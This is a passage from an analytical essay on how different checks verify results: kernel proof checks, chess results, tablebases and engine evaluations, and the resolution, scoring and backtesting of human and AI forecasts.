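The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and the reader checks that the statement expresses the original question. The table scores both checks from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). A high score for delay means a short wait, and a high score for cost means the check takes few resources. The table has two columns for reading because the Riemann and Connes statements differ so much.

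| Dimension | Kernel check | Reading the Riemann statement | Reading the Connes statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Agreement | 3 | 3 | Unknown |
| Openness | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The kernel gets only 2 for coverage because it checks every step of the proof but not why the theorem holds or any accompanying paper. Reading the statement covers even less, because confirming that it is the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Agreement on the Connes statement is unknown because no specialist had given a public verdict.

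Both kinds of check are also open to few people. Anyone can download Sutherland's files, but few people have a computer with 50 to 100 gigabytes of memory, and not many more can read a line of Lean and recognise the Riemann hypothesis. For the Connes statement, only the few people with the right combination of skills could settle the question.

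## Chess: a settled result and disputed moves

A kernel can check a formal proof, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement means what people intended. The result of a chess game needs no such judgment, because the rules define it. Under Article 5 of the laws of chess set by FIDE, the international chess federation, a player wins by checkmating the opponent or when the opponent resigns. The game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, if neither side could ever deliver checkmate, or if the players agree to a draw. Each of these ends the game immediately, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm the result in seconds.

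We can learn little about the play from the result, however. Two players can agree to a draw in a position that one of them is winning, and a player who secretly consults a computer can still deliver a valid checkmate. A spectator who wants to know whether White's twentieth move was good needs other evidence and a definition of "good".

Chess players call a move good in at least three senses. It may keep the position's *game-theoretic value*, the result of perfect play by both sides. It may offer the best *practical chances* against a particular opponent, who may be tired, short of time or unfamiliar with the position. Or it may show *understanding*, as when a coach praises a quiet move because a student can learn a plan from it. These senses can conflict. If a position is lost against perfect play, every legal move keeps its value and is equally good in the first sense, but any competent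 player would still prefer the move that sets the opponent the hardest problems.

### Endgame tablebases

Computers have settled the result of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces. An endgame tablebase records that result for every such position. A program builds the tablebase backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move reaches a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until no marks change, and the remaining positions are draws.

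Tablebases now cover all of the roughly 420 trillion legal positions with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. There are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, and tablebases are available for only some of them. *Op1*, by the free chess site Lichess, describes a partial set that the site put online with Marc Bourzutschky, a long-standing tablebase researcher. The set covers nearly all eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file.

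Restricting the tables to positions where two pawns block each other saves a lot of work. Normally a program can't resolve an eight-piece ending until it knows what happens after every possible pawn promotion, which may require hundreds of other eight-piece tables. Two pawns that block each other can't promote unless something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known. The restricted set makes up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games, because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns. The files take up 63 tebibytes.

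Tablebases have corrected the record of some famous games. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew an ending that White could have won. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Black had exactly one drawing move at move 66. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, but a single tablebase lookup confirms it.

A tablebase rates a move only by whether it leads to a win, a draw or a loss. Suppose a player has 25 legal moves, of which 6 win, 12 draw and 7 lose. The six winning moves tie for best, even if one mates in four moves and another takes seventy. In this sense, "better" and "worse" lose their meaning in tablebase positions, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022).

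Tablebases record a distance to victory, which could break ties among winning moves, but there are several ways to measure it. Lichess lists three measures, which count the moves to checkmate, to the next winning capture or promotion, or to the next winning capture or pawn move. A move that is quickest on one measure may be slower on another. The last measure is the most reliable for avoiding a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Choosing moves by that measure can also lead to pawn moves that look unnatural to people. None of the three measures breaks ties among drawing moves, even if one of those moves sets a difficult trap.

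### What remains unsolved

Nobody knows the game-theoretic value of the starting position. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that chess would be "fully solved one day", because the number of moves that are not "utterly stupid" is tiny. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, agrees that only a few moves in most positions deserve serious thought, and that engines depend on this. But solving chess means proving the result of perfect play by both sides, and the proof must cover the stupid moves too. When a program ignores a move because it looks bad, the move usually is bad, but the program has not proved it.

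Recent work has enlarged the solved part of chess only slightly. Lichess says a full eight-piece tablebase is "not on the horizon". In May 2026, the tablebase programmer syzygy announced a program in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that could in principle build one on ordinary hardware. Syzygy does not expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have solved some nine-piece positions with two pairs of opposing pawns.

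On the theoretical side, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that the rules on repeated positions don't affect the value of chess. Players can currently claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the game ends automatically on the fifth. The value would be the same without these rules, or if the game ended on the second occurrence.

To see why, suppose White can force a win, takes the shortest route, and passes through the same position twice. No captures or pawn moves can have happened in between, since neither can be undone. The only change is a higher fifty-move count, which can only make winning harder. The strategy that wins from the second occurrence would also have won from the first, and sooner, so the route was not the shortest. The theorem simplifies any future attempt to solve chess, but it doesn't establish whether the value is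 a win or a draw.

### What an engine's evaluation means

For positions the tablebases don't cover, players rely on engines, programs that estimate who stands better. The best known is Stockfish, which is free and much stronger than any human. It searches moves and replies to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions, and finds the line in which each side plays the moves that score best for it. The score at the end of that line becomes the evaluation of the current position.

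Stockfish cannot examine every line, because a typical position offers 20 to 40 moves. It drops unpromising lines early and searches important ones more deeply. According to its developers' FAQ, it discards more than 90% of moves, so it sometimes overlooks short checkmates that a plain search would find sooner.

A Stockfish evaluation of +1.00 used to mean that White's advantage was worth about one pawn. The developers have since rescaled the evaluation so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, based on a large set of games that Stockfish played against itself with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move. An evaluation of 0.0 means that the two sides have equal chances and that the game will almost certainly be drawn.

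The developers refit this model from time to time. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records one update, which changed the displayed numbers but not how Stockfish plays. Under the new curve, with about three-quarters of the starting material on the board, the chance of winning from an evaluation *v* is roughly 1/(1 + e^((1 − *v*)/0.199)). The chance of losing is given by the same formula with −*v*, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw.

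| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | Below 0.1% |
| +1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | Below 0.1% |
| +1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | Below 0.1% |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Below 0.1% |

The effect of losing half a pawn therefore depends on the evaluation before the move. A move that takes White from +1.0 to +0.5 lowers the chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, while a move from +0.5 to 0.0 lowers it by about 7. Chess websites often label moves as "blunders" or "brilliant", but these labels come from the websites' own rules, not from Stockfish.

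All these percentages describe one very strong player facing an equal opponent. The developers point out that the chances in an actual game depend on the opponent and the clock, and that a player with a negative evaluation can still beat a weak opponent.

### Where engines disagree or misjudge a position

Engines can be badly wrong about fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that relies on a large neural network and searches far fewer positions. Leela had a lost position but built a fortress. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its own advantage at +7. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which corresponded to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the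 game was a draw.

Monroe and Chalmers later gave the position to their largest network, without any search. It put 92.8% of its weight on the only move that draws and estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw. In another game, Leela trapped a white rook and won, and Stockfish's evaluation turned negative only several moves later. These cases show that a very strong engine can be almost certain and still be wrong. They do not show which engine is wrong more often, because Monroe and Chalmers trained the networks that Leela used in both games and chose examples that show those networks at their best.

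*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, which look hopeless on a count of the pieces but are draws. In one, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against a king and four pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns. Stockfish did not recognise the draw, although it handled some simpler variations correctly. The results suggested that Stockfish misjudges such positions once the difference in material is large enough.

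Comparing the engines' scores does not always show where they disagree. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes that Leela reports the maximum score only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish follows a different convention. The paper also found that Leela breaks consistency rules that any correct evaluation would satisfy. For example, swapping the colours of all the pieces should reverse the evaluation. Such tests can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer, but an evaluation can pass them and still be wrong.

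### Why results say little about moves or small differences in skill

When engines can't settle whether a move was good, the game's result can't either, because each side makes dozens of moves and a player can make a terrible one and still win. In a 2001 game between Korchnoi and Ruslan Ponomariov, White had a winning eight-piece ending and won it, but only after several errors by both sides, which the result doesn't show.

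Results are also weak evidence of who is the better player. Under the Elo system used for chess ratings, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A 10-point advantage gives an expected score of about 0.5144, compared with 0.5 for equally rated players.

Suppose that 60% of the games are draws. To score 0.514 on average, the stronger player must win 21.4% of the games and lose 18.6%. The variance of a single game's score is 0.214 × 1² + 0.6 × 0.5² − 0.514², which is about 0.100, so the standard deviation is 0.316. Over *n* games the standard error of the average is 0.316/√*n*. The edge exceeds two standard errors when

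*n* > (2 × 0.316 / 0.0144)² ≈ 1,930.

At one game a day, that would take more than five years. Even then, the match would be inconclusive about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the observed score as to raise it. The players would need about 3,900 games for an 80% chance of a clear result. In a 14-game match, the standard error is 0.084, almost six times the edge.

The strongest chess engines almost always draw each other from a balanced opening, so testers start many games from openings that already favour one side. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a 2026 thread on a chess programming forum, one user reports a 50,000-game match between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The version without tablebases won 13,671 games, lost 13,853 and drew 22,476. That puts it 1.26 Elo points behind, with an error margin of 1.46. Because the gap is smaller than the margin,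 50,000 games with certain results were not quite enough to show that perfect knowledge of the endgame helps.

Results can still be an excellent basis for training because a computer can produce so many of them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with no human knowledge beyond the rules. Each result gave almost no information about any single move, but over millions of games the good moves led to wins a little more often.

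### Practical chances against people

With enough human games, results can also measure practical chances, at least for common positions. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Lichess players reached them 16.1 million times in October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual score with the score the players' ratings predicted. The difference, or skew, shows which side people find easier to play.

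Park then split the games into two groups with no player accounts in common and tested whether a position's skew in one group predicted its skew in the other. The slope relating them would be near zero if the skews were noise and one if they carried over completely. It was 0.69 after Park removed any advantage that a whole family of openings gave to one side. The pattern also appeared separately in fast and slower games, and again in June 2026. Players on the disfavoured side also spent more time thinking.

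The typical skew is about two percentage points of White's score, or about 12 Elo points, which is slightly more than the edge that took 1,930 games to detect. A player choosing between two openings that Stockfish rates as equal can therefore gain something by looking at human results.

Park does not claim that the positions cause the skews. People choose their openings, and those who like a particular line may play it better than their ratings suggest. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning players to positions, which Park plans to do in a later study.

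Such evidence exists for only a small fraction of positions. The games in Park's main sample contained about 300 million different opening positions, of which only about 254,000 came up at least 50 times in the first half of the month. By the middle of a typical game, the players are in a position that nobody has reached before, so there are no past results to compare moves by.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

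A good move in the remaining sense is one that shows or teaches understanding. This sense raises a problem similar to the one raised by the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a superhuman program can find the right move without giving a reason that anyone can use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn the reasons behind such moves from examples.

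Schut and colleagues first looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the line it chose than along the lines it considered and rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept. The candidates have no names, and each is identified only by a set of positions in which it seems to drive AlphaZero's plan.

Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate concept, then tested it on new ones. This filtering removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them at least as well as AlphaZero's games.

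Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the study. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four of the concepts, four per concept. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no label or explanation of the idea. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
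| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into driving it back with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so in some lines White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

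The gains are modest, and their cause is uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small. The average comes from eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the smallest standard error those results allow is about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement. But the study had no comparison group that saw unrelated AlphaZero moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

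In this study, an answer was "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often, which is probably an improvement, since it plays much better than they do. But nobody checked its choices against a proof, and a player could learn to predict them without understanding why they work. The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood some of the ideas. They called one "useful" but "not natural", and described others as hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

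*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such ideas are difficult to convey. It examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. If the calculations that determine a move don't correspond to human vocabulary, a person may have to learn from examples, as Schut and colleagues' grandmasters did.

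### Whether a stronger engine would settle every dispute

Many chess players would say these disputes are temporary because a stronger engine will settle them. They are right about most everyday arguments. If two club players disagree about whether a move loses a piece, an engine on a phone can answer in a second, and it is more reliable than either player.

This reply is weaker for close cases. A stronger engine is wrong less often, but it doesn't prove that a particular evaluation is right. Unlike a Lean proof, an engine's evaluation can be checked only by more search or another engine. In the fortress game, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions without finding the information that mattered.

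As engines get stronger, their evaluations also become less informative about which move to choose. Stockfish's developers expect an evaluation of 0.0 to come closer to meaning a certain draw as engines improve. A perfect engine would be a tablebase for all 32 pieces, which could rate each move only as winning, drawing or losing. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect engine would probably rate many opening moves as equal, and players would go on arguing about them.

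Those arguments would be about practical chances and understanding, and a perfect engine gives no special insight into either. Practical chances depend on the mistakes people make, so the evidence has to come from human games, as in Park's study, or from a model of human play. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people also try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. Whether a move improves understanding also depends on the student who is studying it.

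### Rating the result and the move

The table uses the same 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) scale as the formal proof table. The result is a check on who won, and the tablebase and engine are checks on whether a move was good.

| Dimension | Result | Tablebase | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 3 | 3 |
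| Agreement | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Openness | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The soundness and completeness scores for the tablebase and the engine concern only a move's game-theoretic value. Both would score lower as checks of practical chances or understanding. The tablebase gets 1 for coverage because most moves in most games occur with far more than seven or eight pieces on the board. The engine gets 2 because it can evaluate a move in any position, though only for its game-theoretic value. The tablebase gets 2 for openness because anyone can look up a position on Lichess for free, but few people could store its 63 tebibytes or rebuild it. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop.

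The engine scores 2 for agreement because of cases such as the fortress. Two copies of the same engine will usually agree, but they share blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence.

No check in the table is best in every respect. The result is sounder than the engine's evaluation but covers less of what players want to know.

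## Forecasts: settled by events, but late

A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. The forecast *resolves* at the end of March, when the bank has either cut rates or not. Anyone can confirm the answer by reading the news, much as anyone who knows the rules can confirm the result of a chess game. But a chess game ends within hours, while a forecast may take a week or thirty years to resolve.

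### Why a resolution is hard to fool

A resolution is a very sound check because the event itself determines the answer. To get a wrong forecast accepted, an optimizing producer would have to change what the central bank does, and hardly any forecaster can. Nobody can leak the answer either, because it does not exist when the forecaster commits to a number. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that models taking ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters on future events, cannot have seen the answers in training.

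The exceptions are events the forecaster can influence. People on the prediction site Manifold post questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", and the person who posted that one can make either answer true. A company that forecasts its own launch date has similar influence over the outcome.

### What one resolution shows about a probability

If a forecaster gives a rate cut a 70% chance and the central bank leaves rates unchanged, that outcome does not refute the forecast, because forecasts of 70% should miss three times in ten. If the bank does cut rates, forecasters who said 55% and 95% can claim the same success. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. To find out whether 70% was a good probability, we need many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

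The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define it as (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

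*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

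No amount of skill can remove the term *q*(1 − *q*) from the score. The term is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance, so anyone who answers mostly questions about rare events gets a low average. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6.

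| Outcome | How often | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.6 | Advantage of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The better forecaster wins by 0.01 on average, but the advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average is 0.092/√*n*, and the gap exceeds two standard errors when

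*n* > (2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 336.

Even then, luck would leave the comparison inconclusive about half the time, as with the chess match between players ten rating points apart. An 80% chance of a clear result takes about 680 questions. The number grows quickly as forecasters get closer. If the second forecaster had said 0.65, the comparison would need more than 1,300 questions.

If each question were about an event ten years away, somebody could still write down all 336 this afternoon, but the comparison would have to wait ten years. The delay would hurt learning even more, because a forecaster has to see the results of one round before revising the method for the next. Five rounds would take five weeks if the questions took a week to resolve, and fifty years if they took ten years. If the forecaster were an AI model, it would probably be out of use before even the first results arrived.

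### When questions move together

The calculation assumed independent questions, but real questions rarely are. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone who, in September 2024, forecasts American politics and economics in 2025. The winner of the presidential election affects many of the answers, so a forecaster who guesses the winner right looks good on all of those questions.

If the advantages on different questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, *n* questions carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the 336 questions carry as much information as about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 20. The correlation is probably higher for questions about the distant future than for questions about next week, because a single war or pandemic can affect nearly all the distant ones.

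Correlated questions also let an optimizing producer exploit a scoreboard without influencing the events. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on one election that is equally likely to go either way. An honest forecaster answers 50% on each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who answers as if one side had already won scores either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad. But half the time the gambler gets a perfect score and tops the table. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to win rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

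### Questions that resolve badly or never

Some resolutions are wrong or disputed. Whether a war "ended by June" may depend on whether a ceasefire counts. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. When researchers used an AI search tool to look up the answers, 1–5% were wrong.

Even a small error rate greatly increases the number of questions needed. If a random 5% of answers in the worked example are wrong, the events appear to happen 68% of the time, and the better forecaster's expected advantage falls from 0.01 to 0.006. Detecting this smaller advantage takes about 970 questions, nearly three times as many as with no errors.

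Conditional forecasts often go unresolved because their condition is not met. For example, "If the bank cuts rates in March, will unemployment fall by June?" has no answer if the bank does not cut. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a researcher must pose about 3,360 such questions to get 336 that resolve. A counterfactual forecast, such as whether unemployment would have fallen if the bank had acted a year earlier, never resolves. Decision-makers mostly need forecasts like these, because they want to know what each option would lead to but can take only one.

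### Testing on past events

The most popular way to avoid waiting for a forecast's outcome is to ask about events that have already happened. In a *backtest*, researchers pick a past date, restrict the forecaster to what people knew then, and compare the forecasts with what followed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) provides 287 such questions in nine fields and limits search tools to material from before each question's date.

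A backtest cannot guarantee that the forecaster doesn't know the answer. Paleka and colleagues describe several leaks, including one that requires no information from the future. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The forecaster can deduce that the answer is no, because the backtest includes only settled questions and a "yes" could not have been settled until 2026. Early resolution gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another.

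Search engines also return later information when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January–September 2024, and got a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

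Leakage from the model's own training data is harder to detect. The standard test compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this test on five leading models using only questions that resolved after their training data ended. The models could not have memorized any of the answers, yet the test flagged four of the five. Models know more about the period close to the end of their training, so they can legitimately forecast events soon afterwards better than later ones, which produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two, however many questions one adds.

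Even a faint memory of an event can badly distort a model's forecasting score. Suppose an event happened and a model with no memory of it would have given it 60%, for a Brier score of 0.16. A model that half remembers the event might give it 80%, which scores 0.04. Perfect memory would score 0, so the partial memory provides three-quarters of the possible improvement.

Researchers can check a backtest for leakage by looking for a sudden jump in scores exactly where the training data ends, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage, at the dates they could test, in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison. A backtest can therefore be informative, but only if researchers have a trustworthy reference from outside it.

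### Checking forecasts against each other

Forecasts can also contradict one another, which can be detected immediately. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one number is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found contradictions in a chess engine's evaluations and also checked forecasts for them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) developed this approach into checks based on ten rules of probability, and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

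They then compared consistency with accuracy. A range of AI forecasters answered two sets of questions whose answers were known, and the researchers calculated how strongly violations of the rules correlated with bad Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would make consistency a perfect stand-in for accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with the models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam.

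| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation rule (an event and its opposite add up to 100%) | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on the knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first row is impressive, but it is the best of ten rules. All ten together did only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Paleka and his co-authors acknowledge that much of the correlation may come from strong models being better at everything.

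They also tried to improve accuracy by building a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the rules they used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy because true probabilities always satisfy the rules, but many false ones do too. For example, a forecaster who gives a hopeless candidate a 90% chance of winning and the rest of the field 10% passes the negation rule, as does one who answers 50% to every question.

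Two years later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) got further. It trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The gain shrank to 2.7% when the small model could not see the reasoning. Moving the forecasts to the nearest fully consistent set improved the score by only 2.8%, and having a language model reconcile them without special training made it 4% worse. But the small model's training also rewarded accuracy on questions that had already resolved, so the method still depended on waiting for outcomes.

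Paleka, Sudhir and their colleagues also published 3,000 consistency tests built from questions that resolve by 2028. The tests can rank forecasters today, but we won't know until 2028 whether the ranking was right.

### Shorter questions and market prices

A researcher who wants events to settle forecasts soon can ask about the near future, but the results lose relevance to the distant future. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts in a tournament about long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) were about equally accurate on them. Thirty-eight questions are too few to distinguish forecasters as close in accuracy as those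 in the worked example. Even a forecaster who was clearly more accurate over three years might not be better at predicting the next fifty, since people can do well on short-term questions mostly by knowing the current situation and assuming it will continue.

Prediction markets give a probability for an event on any date before it is settled. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. But the price is itself only a forecast, so scoring forecasters by how close they are to it measures their agreement with traders and penalises anyone who has noticed something the traders missed.

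Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the company's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were overconfident by the market's standard, but the cut came. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, presents this as skill, but it is a single question. Moving from 92% to 100% improved the forecasters' Brier score on it by 0.0064.

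### AI against superforecasters

All these difficulties affect the question of whether AI now forecasts as well as the best people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses "market" questions from prediction sites and "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. In early 2026, the institute's post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

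AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Tests of whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave *p*-values from 0.14 to 0.41. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of them in preliminary results.

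That could mean the systems are equally good or that there were too few questions to tell. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally forecast. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

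Dominus also asked what a good score on market questions shows. ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. On its 0–100 scale, where always answering 50% earns 50, copying that price would have earned about 70.9 in August. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries did no better than copying the price. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

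Nobody has shown that the leading systems copy market prices, and the superforecasters saw prices too. But the possibility matters to anyone who wants to use AI where no market exists to supply a price.

A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the stale human baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI has therefore caught up, or nearly so, with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. There can be no comparable evidence yet for questions that take a decade to resolve.

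### Todd's review of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are a good example of late verdicts, because people made many numerical ones in 2025. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of them, including his own, with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated progress, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

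| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. He counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced the month before his review, as doing so. His Brier score on that question is 0.86, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. That counts against him, though even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about one in fourteen of their 7% forecasts come true.

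Todd's misses are less independent than they look in a list. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend held. The test scores and revenue all depend on that trend to some degree, so they are closer to a handful of independent tests of his forecasting than to a dozen. Someone who had confidently forecast that the speed-up would last would look brilliant now, but might only have been lucky, like the election gambler who is right half the time.

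The choice of forecasts also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median answers were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters did fairly well over a year and much worse over the next nine months, when the same trend had longer to continue.

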